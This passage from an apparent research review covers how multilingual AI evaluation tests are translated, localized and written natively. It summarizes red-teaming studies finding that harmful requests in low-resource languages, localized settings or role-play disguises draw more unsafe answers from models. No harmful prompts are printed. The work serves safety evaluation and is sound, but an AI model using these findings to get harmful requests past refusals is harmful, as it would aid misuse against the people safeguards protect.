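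Many teams combine the two approaches by having people correct a machine translation. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of the MMLU exam in 42 languages that started from Google Translate output. Paid professionals then reviewed a sample of the questions in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish, and edited 38.5 percent of them on average. Volunteers in 11 other languages edited 17.7 percent. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the time and money available rather than to better translations. Some edits only made a sentence smoother, so neither figure is an error rate.

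Newer translation programs still make serious mistakes in smaller languages. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026), three raters with a background in Icelandic linguistics judged samples from 12 Icelandic tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated the same American science questions for two of the tests. The raters found 55 percent of the items valid in one and 20 percent in the other, so the instructions given to a translation program and the checks on its output can matter a great deal.

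Even the better version changed Louis Pasteur's name to "Louis Guðmundsson", apparently because the model had been told to use Icelandic names. One published question in the other version was just the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. By contrast, the raters found no severely flawed items in a test that people had translated and adapted. But the raters knew which tests were machine translations, which may have made them stricter.

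### Why back-translation can approve a bad translation

In back-translation, one person translates an item, another translates the result back into English, and the researchers compare the two English versions. The study of mental health stigma in English and Chinese used this check. The method is popular partly because researchers can use it without reading the other language, but its main weakness is that they compare only the English versions and don't examine the translation itself.

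Ingimundarson and colleagues found an error that this check could easily miss. It was in Belebele, a reading test available in many languages, in a question whose answer options were all countries or similar places. The correct answer was Turkey, but the Icelandic version had *kalkúnn*, the bird, instead of *Tyrkland*. A back-translator would turn *kalkúnn* into "turkey", and the two English versions would differ by one capital letter. An Icelandic reader would see a bird in a list of countries. (Belebele's creators say that people translated it without machine translation, but Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the Icelandic translators used some.)

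Back-translation can miss other errors. If a translator renders an idiom word for word, the back-translation may restore the English idiom even though the translation makes no sense. A skilled back-translator may guess what a clumsy sentence was supposed to say and write that instead. French *tu* and *vous* both become "you" in English, so back-translation would also miss a message that is too familiar for its setting. If the same language model translates in both directions, it may make the same mistake twice.

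Back-translation can also make a good translation look bad. The German *Es regnet in Strömen* is a good translation of "It's raining cats and dogs", but its literal back-translation is "It's raining in streams".

In *Assessing the use of back translation*, Behr (2017) examined how well back-translation had worked for the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey. When other people repeated the comparison between the original English and the back-translated English, they didn't consistently flag the same problems. Native speakers also checked the translations directly and found that back-translation had caught some real problems, but had also raised quite a few false alarms and missed many other problems. Behr and Hanke (2019) consider back-translation especially problematic as the only check. A researcher who can't read the language can still use it to find questions to ask a native speaker, as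 long as the native speaker reads the translation itself.

### What changes in an accurate translation

A translation can be accurate and still give the model a different message. The examples below are invented.

| What changes | English item | Accurate translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness (translationese) | My head hurts. | Spanish: *Mi cabeza duele.* | The sentence is grammatical, but most speakers would write *Me duele la cabeza*. |
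| Form of address | Can you help me? | French: *Peux-tu m'aider ?* or *Pouvez-vous m'aider ?* | The translator has to choose between a familiar and a formal "you". |
| Idiom | I'm at the end of my rope. | German: *Ich kann nicht mehr.* | "I can't go on" can mean simple exhaustion, but it may sound more alarming. |
| Gender marking | My friend is angry with me. | Spanish: *Mi amiga está enfadada conmigo.* | The friend is now a woman. |
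| Directness | Could you write to my landlord? | Polish: *Czy mógłbyś napisać do właściciela mieszkania?* | This is more tentative than *Napisz* ("Write"), an ordinary way to ask in Polish. |
| Local sense | The waiter was rude. Is it wrong to leave no tip? | Any accurate Japanese version | People in Japan don't usually tip, so there is no dilemma. |

Better translators can fix the Spanish headache item, but in French they still have to choose between *tu* and *vous*, because there is no neutral "you". In the Polish request, they also have to address the chatbot as male or female. A team should make such choices by a written rule, for example that every user addresses the chatbot informally. If a choice might affect the answers, the team can run both versions. If *tu* and *vous* produce equally good advice, the choice probably doesn't matter for that item. Replacing the tip with a local dilemma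 is localization, and it creates a different item.

A test design that works in one language may be impossible in another. Ingimundarson and colleagues describe a test of gender bias that needed pairs of translations differing only in the gender of a job title. This is easy in Italian, which has *il professore* and *la professoressa*. But Icelandic mostly uses masculine job titles for everyone, and an earlier count found that 381 of 394 were masculine. The model that produced the translations made up feminine words, and for "professor" it added titles like "Sir" and "Mrs", which Icelanders now rarely use. Results from those items would be weak evidence about gender bias in real Icelandic.

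### Finding the item that doesn't fit

Test developers also check the results for signs of bad translation. One sign is differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder or easier in one language than the overall difference between the languages explains. In an invented example, researchers send each of 20 harmful requests to a model 100 times in English and 100 times in language B, and count the safe answers.

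| Items | Safe answers in English | Safe answers in language B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 (each) | 82% | 79% | −3 |
| 13 to 18 (each) | 76% | 72% | −4 |
| 19 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | −40 |
| Average of all 20 | 80% | 75% | −5 |

The model's average safety score is 5 points lower in language B, but 3.2 points lower without item 20. No other item falls by more than 4 points, so the researchers should inspect item 20 before they draw any conclusion about the language.

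The team might find a translation error. For example, the English item might ask how to build a gun, while the translation uses a word that usually means a toy gun. The tested model then helps with something harmless, but the model judge has only the English version of the request and marks the help as unsafe. The team should then correct the item and run it again.

The translation could also be fine, and the model may give dangerous help with this one subject in language B. That would be the most important result in the study, so researchers shouldn't delete an item just because it stands out. Testing models from several companies can help. If they all do badly on item 20, the translation is more likely to be the cause than if only one does, although the models could all have the same weakness.

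The number of runs matters too. With 100 runs in each language, the standard error of the difference for item 20 is about 6 points, so a 40-point drop is clearly unusual. With five runs, the standard error would be about 28 points, and chance alone could produce some large drops.

For tests that people take, developers usually compare test takers from the two language groups who have similar total scores. If one group still does much worse on a question, that question needs attention. This method can't find a problem that affects every question equally. If all the translations sound stiff and official, the effect of that wording will look like a difference between the languages.

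### How much translation quality moves the results

Translation errors are associated with lower scores. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) studied exam questions that DeepL had translated from English into other European languages. Language models marked the errors, and the researchers compared these marks with the answers of eight other models. The chance of a correct answer was 6 to 8 points lower when a translation contained at least one marked error, after accounting for whether the model had answered the English question correctly.

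Some of the errors changed what a question tested. In one French item, the answer "Wrong" became *Faux* ("false"), which turned a moral judgment into a factual one. In a Slovenian math problem, feet became meters, which made the calculation invalid.

GPT-5.2 marked errors in the translations behind 63 percent of the answers, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. This estimate is rough because GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were, and because questions that are hard to translate may also be hard to answer for other reasons.

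Thellmann and colleagues estimated that removing the translation errors would leave the ranking of the models almost unchanged, which is reassuring for someone choosing the best model for French. The errors still distort comparisons between French and English, because they lower only the French score.

Translation can also make a test too easy. Du and colleagues took 100 items from each of two tests, including XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. They gave 25 models three versions of each item: the English original, the test's existing human translation, and a new translation by a language model.

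| Test | English | Translated by a language model | Translated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele (13 languages) | 98.8% | 97.7% | 94.1% |
| XNLI (10 languages) | 91.2% | 87.1% | 81.2% |

The models scored higher on the machine translation than on the human one in all 23 combinations of test and language, and in 12 the difference was too large to be chance. The apparent gap between English and the other languages was more than twice as large with the human translation. In Tamil, the gap on Belebele was 15.3 points with the human translation and 6.2 with the machine translation.

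Du and colleagues think machine translations stay close to the English wording, which makes them easier for models. If so, a team that translates its test with a language model will underestimate how much worse it serves users in other languages. But the human translations may also contain more errors, such as the turkey in the Icelandic Belebele. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so bilingual readers would have to rate both versions of each item without knowing which was which.

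A higher score is therefore weak evidence of a better translation. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) uses higher scores as evidence that a new translation method improves on existing ones, along with a model judge's preference for the new translations in Ukrainian, Romanian and Lithuanian. The judge's preference supports the claim more directly, because the higher scores could also mean that the new translations are closer to English.

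Using different kinds of translation for different languages can produce a false ranking of them. On the safety tests in Du and colleagues' main comparison, accuracy fell by 15 points in Swahili and only 5 in Tamil, although the models did slightly worse in Tamil overall. The researchers give as the reason that people had translated the Swahili items on toxic language, while a language model had translated the Tamil ones. A team that can afford human translation for only some languages should add machine translations for those languages too, so that it can compare all the languages on machine-translated items.

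### What Global-MMLU found

Singh and colleagues also had at least three people review each of 2,850 original English MMLU questions. The reviewers judged that 28 percent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Of those that involved a region, 84.9 percent were about North America or Europe. The culture-dependent group included every sampled question from the subject Moral Scenarios. The instructions for that subject specify the moral standards of the United States, so an accurate Hindi translation still tests a model on American morals.

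Compared with the ranking of 14 models on the full sample, there were on average 5.7 changes of rank per language on the culture-dependent questions and 3.4 on the rest. Singh and colleagues conclude that culture distorts rankings based on translated tests, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The other questions made up 72 percent of the full sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one. The two groups also cover different subjects. The humanities account for 56 percent of the culture-dependent questions and 10 percent of the others, and some models may just be better at the humanities.

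Singh and colleagues then compared human and machine translations of the culture-dependent questions in three languages. In French, the models generally did better on the human translation. In Korean, the difference was smaller for some models. In Yoruba, a low-resource language, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translation. They suggest that much of the Yoruba text used to train models is machine-translated, so machine-translated questions resemble it more closely. If so, a high score on such a test could overstate how well a model understands what Yoruba speakers write.

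The French result differs from that of Du and colleagues, whose models scored higher on the machine translation in French as well, though by amounts that chance could explain. The two studies used different translations, models and questions; the earlier one tested models from 2024 and used Google Translate. Neither study measured open-ended behavior such as giving advice. Their results give good reason to expect that the choice of translator affects such behavior too, but the effect may differ in size or direction.

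### When there are too many items to read

Twenty vignettes in five languages make 100 translations, and two speakers of each language can read all 20 in their language in an afternoon. Larger tests usually get only a partial check. For IndicSafe, bilingual reviewers read 50 to 100 of the 500 prompts in each language.

Checking a sample of translations can show how common errors are, but it leaves most of them in place. If 25 of 500 translations are bad, a random sample of 50 will contain two or three of them on average. The team would learn that roughly 5 percent are bad, but about 22 bad items would remain in the test after it fixed the ones it found.

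Software can help find the rest. The team can translate every item with two programs and send people the items on which the translations differ. Gaikwad tried a version of this by keeping only the requests for which two programs produced reasonably similar wording, and the unsafe response rate for each language changed by at most 2.4 points. This check can't catch errors that both programs make, but looking for items with unusual results, like item 20, may catch some of them.

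Someone should also check the English items for errors before translation. Thellmann and colleagues found an English science question that said "terrestrial plants" where it should have said "planets". The German version translated "plants" correctly as *Pflanzen*, so comparing it with the English would not have revealed the error.

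## Writing items natively and localizing them

A translated test covers only the situations that its English-speaking authors thought of, even after a team corrects every error in it. To cover other situations, the team can write items natively or localize existing ones.

The tipping dilemma shows how much the items each method produces can differ from the English original. The Japanese items below are invented and given in English.

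| Kind of item | Question | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Translated | The waiter was rude. Is it wrong to leave no tip? | Only the language, although diners in Japan don't usually tip |
| Localized | The attendant at our inn was rude. Is it wrong not to give her *kokorozuke*? | The custom, which is now a small gift of money that some guests give staff at traditional inns |
| Natively written | I can't afford the usual 30,000 yen for a friend's wedding. Is it rude to give 10,000? | The whole dilemma |

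The localized question still asks whether bad service justifies withholding money. But *kokorozuke* is optional, so withholding it matters less than leaving no tip in the United States. Someone in Japan might well ask the third question, but it has no English counterpart for comparison.

### Who writes the items, and about what

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) describes Aya Red-teaming, a set of harmful prompts for finding weaknesses in models. Researchers paid native speakers of eight languages, including Hindi, Serbian and Filipino, to write roughly 900 prompts per language based on a list of harm categories. The speakers also translated their prompts into English and labeled each harm as global or local. People everywhere would recognize a global harm, such as a death threat. Fully understanding a local harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. For example, a nickname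 might insult one ethnic group but look innocent to outsiders.

A fixed list of categories makes languages easier to compare, but it also steers prompt writers toward the harms on the list. For one part of *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) let native speakers from seven Southeast Asian countries choose the topics. The speakers came up with 1,338 topics, including customs, taboos and beliefs, and then wrote safe and unsafe prompts about them in English and in their own language.

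*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model with web search to propose local harms in ten countries. It has 25 harm categories shared by all the countries and 25 more for each country. One of the Korean categories is fraud involving *jeonse*, a large deposit that tenants pay instead of monthly rent. Models also drafted the requests, and two native speakers per country ranked the candidates and rejected unsuitable ones.

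This method is fast, but a web search is likely to miss problems that few people have written about. The choice of annotators probably matters too. The two annotators in each country agreed 93 to 98 percent of the time on whether a candidate was valid, but only moderately on how good it was, so a different pair might have chosen a noticeably different set of 25 categories.

Regulation is another source of local content. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its risk categories from 17 regional sources on AI regulation. This gives each category a documented basis but could leave out harms that no regulator has addressed.

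According to Choi and colleagues, LinguaSafe combines native, translated and adapted items under one list of harms. Anyone who uses such a mixture to compare two languages should check that both have similar shares of each kind of item, as with a mixture of human and machine translations.

| Dataset | Who drafts the items | Where local content comes from | Natively written? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Red-teaming | Native speakers | The authors, guided by a list of harms | Yes |
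| SEA-SafeguardBench | Native speakers for one part, with translated items in the others | Topics chosen by the authors, and lists of things not to do in each country | Partly |
| XL-SafetyBench | Language models | A model's web search, with native speakers choosing from the results | No |
| LinguaSafe | A mixture | Native and adapted items | Partly |

Native speakers are not necessarily typical users. All the annotators for XL-SafetyBench had lived in their country for at least 15 years and had at least a bachelor's degree. They can probably recognize an unnatural sentence, but a team studying advice to farmers or teenagers would need writers who know those groups well.

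Localization also takes longer than correcting a translation. For *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a safety test in seven African languages, translators took 4 to 6 minutes to correct a machine-translated prompt and 7 to 10 minutes if they also had to localize it. They earned 50 cents per prompt, or roughly $3 to $4.30 an hour for localization. The researchers say they set the rate with the translators and that it matched the translators' quotes.

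### When native speakers disagree

People from the same place can disagree about whether an item is harmful. For another part of SEA-SafeguardBench, four annotators labeled requests for content about local taboos, along with a model's responses. They disagreed more about these than about generic topics. For example, they disagreed about whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe.

Tasawong and colleagues used the majority's label where there was one and labeled the rest "sensitive". The programs they tested could answer only "safe" or "harmful", so the main results count sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. A program could therefore lose points for accepting a response that half the annotators also accepted.

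XL-SafetyBench discards a candidate if either annotator rejects it as invalid. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), native speakers discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Both methods work well for deciding whether a sentence is natural, but less well for moral questions, because they can remove the cases on which people in a community really differ.

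Suppose ten people in Lucknow read the message from the woman whose father wants her to quit her job, and five think she should move out. A team that discussed the case until everyone agreed would lose the most useful finding, that the readers were evenly divided.

### Everyday scenarios

Most items in these datasets are harmful requests or content about harm, but XL-SafetyBench also has 100 everyday scenarios per country. In each, a user asks for help with an ordinary task and mentions in passing something that would cause offense or break a local law. The subjects include gifts, food, mourning, public behavior and forms of address.

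One of the Turkish sensitivities is that people consider it disrespectful to throw bread away. A user might ask for a cleaning plan after a party and say that the leftover bread is going in the trash. The model passes if it points out the problem without being asked.

Choi and colleagues found that the models that best resisted harmful requests were not always the best at detecting local sensitivities. A team that tests only refusals could miss this weakness. But the scoring assumes that the model should always point out the sensitivity, and some users in Türkiye may already know the custom and not care about it.

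These scenarios test whether a model knows a custom and notices that it applies, but not how well it advises someone with conflicting obligations, like the woman in Lucknow. To collect such dilemmas, a team could ask writers for situations they or people they know have faced, and ask others from the same place whether each one is believable. The writers should change any identifying details.

### Separating language from content

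A drawback of writing items natively is that the content changes along with the language. If a model gives unsafe help with 4 percent of generic English requests and 15 percent of requests written in another language about local matters, nobody can tell which change caused the 11-point difference. The developers might spend months improving the model's grammar when the problem is that it doesn't recognize local scams.

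The remedy is to test both kinds of content in both languages. The rates below are invented.

| | Generic content | Local content |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4% | 9% |
| Other language | 7% | 15% |

Changing only the language adds 3 points (7 − 4), and changing only the content adds 5 (9 − 4). If these effects were additive, changing both would give a rate of 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 percent. The actual rate is 15 percent, so the combination adds another 3 points.

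How the team compares the rates determines whether the combination needs its own explanation. Local content makes the unsafe response rate 2.25 times as high in English (9/4) and 2.14 times as high in the other language (15/7), so its relative effect is about the same in both. Reporting all four rates lets readers make either comparison.

The effect of the combination is also hard to measure because chance affects all four rates. With 200 separate requests in each cell, the standard error of the estimate would be about 4 points, which is larger than the effect. Lowering it to 1.5 points would take about 1,400 requests per cell, although using the same requests in both languages should reduce the number needed.

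A team also has to decide who produces the fourth set of items, the local ones in English. If it translates them from the other language, the English local items may contain translationese while the English generic ones don't. SEA-SafeguardBench had the same people write both versions of its local prompts, which may help. Some items, such as those that depend on slang or wordplay, may have no good English version and can't be part of this comparison.

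SEA-SafeguardBench allows a similar comparison for safeguard models, which label texts as safe or harmful. Tasawong and colleagues scored 20 of these models on a scale where 100 means the model perfectly separates harmful texts from safe ones. The average score was 5.7 points lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English on translated generic prompts, and a similar 6.1 points lower on local prompts that people had written.

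The local prompts weren't harder, either. In English, GPT-4o scored 94.9 on the generic prompts and 98.9 on the local ones. This could be because the prompt writers were asked for both safe and unsafe prompts, which may have made the two unusually easy to tell apart. GPT-4o scored only 65.2 on the requests for content about local taboos, but many of those had no majority label.

### Whether local content causes more failures

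Direct comparisons of localized and generic items give conflicting results. Akinode and colleagues found more failures with local content. They made two sets from the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public English test. One kept the original Western setting, and two native speakers adapted the other to African settings. Translators then corrected machine translations of both sets.

The researchers also ran both sets in English, so their results fill all four cells. The table gives the unsafe response rate averaged over nine models and six African languages. (It leaves out isiXhosa, which has no results for one of the models.)

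| | Western setting | African setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5.8% | 17.0% |
| African languages | 15.3% | 20.5% |

The African setting adds 11.2 points to the rate in English but only 5.2 in the African languages, so the combined effect of setting and language is 6 points lower than the sum of their separate effects. In English, the setting raised the rate for all nine models. The adapted requests are therefore harder for models to refuse even when they aren't written in an African language.

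The setting may not be the whole reason. Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that the adapted requests usually contain more detail and are not direct equivalents of the originals. In one example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about how schools cheat in two Ugandan national exams. A journalist might ask the second question, so a model has more reason to answer it. Companies may also have trained their models to refuse requests like those in JailbreakBench, which has been public since 2024.

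TukaBench has another 343 requests about African situations, on which models failed about as often as on the adapted set. Data collectors in Nigeria wrote these requests in English rather than in the target languages, and translators then localized them. The team also removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which makes a high failure rate more likely. Both sets of results depend on a model judge that agreed with the majority of human raters on only 65 percent of the African-language answers the raters checked.

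Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, kept more of each request the same. They used a model to replace the harmful words in English requests with labeled gaps, translate the rest, and fill the gaps with generic terms or local ones. A harmless equivalent would be "How do I get tickets for [event]?", completed with "a concert" or the name of a local festival.

Localization lowered the unsafe response rate for most of the seven leading open models compared. On requests from the HarmBench test, the rate fell from 13.1 to 5.9 percent for Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, but rose from 10.1 to 12.4 percent for the smaller Apertus-8B. Whether localization raises or lowers the rate can depend on the source of the requests, even for one model. On requests from a second source, it lowered Apertus-8B's rate from 10.5 to 8.7 percent.

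In these comparisons, the model that inserted the local terms could also reword the rest of the request. To isolate the effect of the terms, Neuwinger and colleagues repeated the test with the rest of the wording fixed, using two models and twelve languages.

| | Apertus-8B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Generic terms | 11.2% | 14.0% |
| Local terms, same wording | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Local terms, rephrased | 13.9% | 14.4% |

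The models failed about equally often with generic and local terms, but often on different requests. For one model, only 45% of the requests that failed with at least one kind of term failed with both. For the other, it was 40%.

Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that localized items expose failures that translation alone misses. This is plausible, but two sets of generic terms might also produce failures that overlap only partly. On the second source of requests, depending on the model, 60 to 92 percent of unsafe answers came from templates that failed with some generic terms but not others. The paper doesn't report the overlap between two generic sets, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from localization.

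Language models also wrote and checked nearly all of these items. Safety experts who spoke 11 of the languages rated a sample as natural (4.43 out of 5 on average), but all of those languages except Chinese were European. The ratings therefore can't show whether the Hausa or Yoruba items are natural.

Oppong and colleagues studied the long lists of numbers that four small open models use to represent prompts internally. They averaged these numbers for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for safe ones, which gave a direction associated with refusal in English. They calculated the same difference for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, once with literal translations of the harmful prompts and once with versions that native speakers had localized.

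They compared these directions using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In the three models with detailed results, the literal and localized directions had similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. The English and literal directions had similarities between −0.15 and 0.14 in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, and 0.46 in the other, Swahili in Llama.

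This suggests that the language matters more than the localization in these models, but the method probably exaggerates how similar the literal and localized prompts are. Both calculations subtract the same safe prompts, which makes the two directions more alike. Averages can also match when a model treats individual prompts differently, so the result is compatible with the different failures that Neuwinger and colleagues found. Oppong and colleagues did not calculate how often the models gave harmful help because they consider model judges unreliable in these languages.

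*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study of Korean, found the opposite of TukaBench. It tested 670 requests about national security and public safety in English and Korean, with American and with Korean names and institutions. In English, using Korean names and institutions instead of American ones lowered the harm score for all 14 models. The average drop across both languages was about 4 points. Switching from English to Korean had a larger effect, about 10 points on a separate set of requests with no local references.

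These requests used disguises such as role-play, which experts had refined against mainly American models. Translation may have made the disguises less convincing. When Lee and colleagues removed them and used short, direct requests, the average difference between the languages fell to about 1 point. Five open models then helped with harmful requests more often in Korean than in English, by 6 points on average. The harm score also depends on how much dangerous detail an answer contains, so scores for Korean settings could be lower partly because models know less about Korean institutions.

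### Why the results differ

The studies used different languages, models and scoring methods, but they also meant different things by local content.

| Study | How the local version differs | What the researchers measured | Effect of local content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akinode and colleagues | People adapted the request, often adding detail | Unsafe response rate | Higher, especially in English |
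| Neuwinger and colleagues | A model inserted local terms and sometimes rephrased the request | Unsafe response rate | Lower for most models, and little change with the wording fixed |
| Oppong and colleagues | Native speakers reworded the request | Similarity inside the model | Very small |
| Lee and colleagues | People replaced American names and institutions | Harm score | Lower |

One possible explanation is that putting local names into an existing request changes little, while asking for something new exposes more weaknesses. Two other Korean datasets, CAGE and KSAFE-MM, offer some support. Lee and colleagues say that local content led to more failures in both, and they point out that KSAFE-MM includes new requests about Korean history and society. But KSAFE-MM also uses images, which could explain part of the difference.

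A direct test would start with 100 generic requests and make two local versions of each. In one, a native speaker would replace only the names and institutions. In the other, the speaker would rewrite the request as a local person might phrase it. A second speaker would check that the help requested is the same in every version, and the team would run each version in both languages. If only the rewritten versions caused more failures than the generic requests, replacing names and institutions would not be enough to make a translated test represent local risks.

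## Building mixed-language test items

Most test writers keep each item in one language, so even a test set written by native speakers can leave out mixed-language messages like "boss ko mail likhna hai". A team can collect such messages from real users, ask bilinguals to write them, or generate them from existing text.

### Collecting or commissioning mixed text

Real messages contain users' own spelling and language switches, but they are hard to turn into test items because they usually have no known correct answer and no single-language version. It may also be unclear which language the user wants in reply. *OLA* examined 335 Korean-English conversations from the WildChat log and found that the user specified the reply language in only 45. It therefore took 60 real instructions from the log, such as a request to explain a passage, and used GPT-4o to write new passages for them.

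Asking bilinguals to write gives a team more control over the subject. For *PINGPONG*, Farhansyah, Zhafran and colleagues (2026) had groups of two to four people chat on Discord, a messaging service, for 15 minutes about an assigned topic. Participants could mix languages whenever it felt natural. The team collected 100 conversations in each of five language combinations, including Hausa with English and a mixture of Algerian Arabic, Standard Arabic and French.

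The researchers also had GPT-4o write conversations on the same topics. In the two-person chats, people often answered a message from several turns earlier, while GPT-4o's speakers nearly always answered the last one. Yet the human and generated chats mixed languages to almost the same degree (0.53 and 0.54 on a version of the code-mixing index), so a team that checked only the index would have missed the difference in how speakers replied.

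Raters found the human two-person chats more natural than the generated ones (2.73 to 2.18 on a three-point scale), although they agreed with each other only slightly. The gap was large for the Algerian mixture (2.94 to 1.21) and negligible for Indonesian and English (2.72 to 2.69), so generated text may be good enough for one pair of languages but not for another.

These participants were writing to each other, so their messages may differ from what they would send a chatbot. A team studying advice could instead ask bilinguals to type a request as they would to a chatbot.

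### Generating a mixed sentence by rule

Generation is cheap and gives every mixed item a single-language original. Most methods start from Myers-Scotton's matrix language frame, in which one language (the matrix language) supplies the grammar and the other supplies some of the words. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, applied a simple version to 2,242 Hindi questions. The steps are easy to follow on an invented sentence:

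*Kal meri behen ki shaadi hai aur mujhe tohfa khareedna hai.* (My sister's wedding is tomorrow and I have to buy a gift.)

1. Choose Hindi as the matrix language and keep its word order.
2. Set aside the function words, which stay in Hindi: *meri* (my), *ki* (of), *hai* (is), *aur* (and), *mujhe* (to me).
3. List the content words: *kal* (tomorrow), *behen* (sister), *shaadi* (wedding), *tohfa* (gift), *khareedna* (to buy).
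4. Decide how many to replace. Singh aimed for 40 percent, which is two of these five.
5. Look up the English words in a bilingual dictionary and put them in the same places.

The result depends heavily on which two words the program picks.

| Words replaced | Result | How it sounds |
|---|---|---|
| *behen*, *tohfa* | Kal meri sister ki shaadi hai aur mujhe gift khareedna hai. | Ordinary |
| *kal*, *khareedna* | Yesterday meri behen ki shaadi hai aur mujhe tohfa buy hai. | Wrong |

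The second sentence has two faults. *Kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow", and a dictionary alone isn't enough to choose between them. "Buy hai" is also ungrammatical, because the English verb needs *karna* after it (*buy karna hai*). The full theory rules this out because the verb has lost its Hindi ending, but word-for-word replacement doesn't include that constraint.

Using English as the matrix language and replacing the nouns with Hindi ones gives "My behen's shaadi is tomorrow and I have to buy a tohfa." The sentence is grammatical but sounds odd, because few people would use *tohfa* in an English sentence when "gift" is common even in Hindi.

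A language model can avoid some of these errors. *Lost in the Mix* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet replace suitable nouns in each sentence with blanks, then fill the blanks from a translation of the sentence. The translation would already contain the right word, such as "tomorrow", which would remove the need to guess. However, only GPT-4o, and no bilingual reader, judged the quality of this text.

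### What bilingual readers object to

The broadest check by bilinguals is in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026). Its dataset, CodeMixQA, mixes English with 12 other languages. Four of these, all from South Asia, appear both in their own script and in romanized form, which makes 16 variants. GPT-5.2 rewrote 1,000 factual questions in four ways for each variant. Speakers rated samples for naturalness on a scale of 1 to 5, and 11 models answered the questions.

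| Version | Naturalness | Average model score (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| English original | Not rated | 16.9 |
| Words replaced at random | 3.53 | 14.5 |
| Model told to mix naturally | 3.68 | 14.6 |
| English grammar kept | 2.99 | 14.9 |
| Other language's grammar kept | 3.88 | 14.4 |

Readers clearly preferred sentences built on the non-English language's grammar. Models scored only half a point higher with English grammar, so a team can use the construction people find natural with little loss in model performance.

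The raters' comments are more useful than the averages. Spanish-English phrases such as "In which año did" failed because the sentence switched from one language's grammar to the other's. In Korean, the model switched languages inside fixed expressions ("recreational 수학" for recreational mathematics) and wrote dates in day-month-year order, while Korean puts the year first. It also put Korean spellings of English loanwords, such as 시리즈 for "series", into English sentences.

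The Hindi rater scored mixed sentences that kept Hindi grammar 4.93 for naturalness in Hindi script and 4.54 in Latin letters, although, according to the same feedback, people mostly write such mixtures in Latin letters. Raters were asked about fluency, and a sentence can be fluent in a script nobody would use for it. Nine of the 12 languages had only one rater, and many raters worked in language research, so another reader might have scored the same sentences quite differently.

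### Whether mixing lowers scores

Models usually score lower on mixed-language questions than on English ones. This alone doesn't show that mixing is the cause, because the model may be worse at the other language. To separate the two explanations, researchers need the model's scores in each language alone.

Mohamed and colleagues report all four scores. They tested eight open models on reading, exam and inference questions. They replaced nouns in English text with Arabic, French, German or Chinese ones, and nouns in text in those languages with English ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

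| Model and other language | English only | English, foreign nouns | Other language, English nouns | Other language only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Arabic | 57 | 47 | 48 | 35 |
| Llama 70B, Arabic | 70 | 66 | 66 | 61 |
| Qwen 72B, Arabic | 69 | 65 | 66 | 63 |
| Qwen 72B, French | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |

In the three Arabic rows, both mixtures score between English and Arabic. Arabic with English nouns scores higher than Arabic alone, and the gain is largest for the model that is weakest in Arabic. In the French row, English with French nouns scores lower than either language alone, so the mixing itself seems to lower the score by about three points. Llama 70B also scored below both languages with German or French nouns, but by only about one point.

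Replacing about 20 percent of the words at random lowered scores roughly as much as replacing nouns by rule, so grammar made little difference to the models. Telling a model that the text was mixed had unpredictable effects. It raised Qwen 72B's score on English with Chinese nouns to 72 percent, above its score on English alone, and lowered Llama 70B's score from 67 to 50 percent.

Singh also includes English-only and Hindi-only controls. Llama 3.1 8B answered 86.4 percent of questions correctly in English, 24.2 percent in Hindi and 24.4 percent in mixed Hindi and English. Accuracy therefore fell with the switch to Hindi, and mixing in English words made almost no difference. The size of the drop is less certain because the Hindi set included questions with no English counterpart. The scoring also compared each answer with the wording of a single reference answer, so a correct answer in another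 language could be marked wrong. That may be why Mistral scored under 1 percent in Hindi.

CodeMixQA has only an English control. Winata and colleagues report a relative drop of about 11 percent, or about two points on the average score. GPT-4.1 fell from 40.1 to 36.8 and GPT-OSS 120B from 28.3 to 22.2, while the score of the small Qwen3 4B did not change. Romanized questions were harder for some models and easier for others.

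*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) also compares only with English. It mixes English with romanized Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati or Tamil at levels labeled 25, 50 and 75 percent, across seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.7 percent in English to 63.4, 61.9 and 61.2 percent at the three levels. Most of the loss came at the first level, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that heavier mixing causes severe decline. The levels are also closer together than their labels suggest, since the average code-mixing index rose only from 25 to 36.

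Some of the other results in *Indi-RomCoM* look unreliable. Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B have identical scores at every level, which would almost never happen with three different models. The romanization is also odd in places. One Tamil example spells the word for "question" as *ghelvi*, where people would normally type *kelvi*. A model may fail on such an item because of a spelling no user would type.

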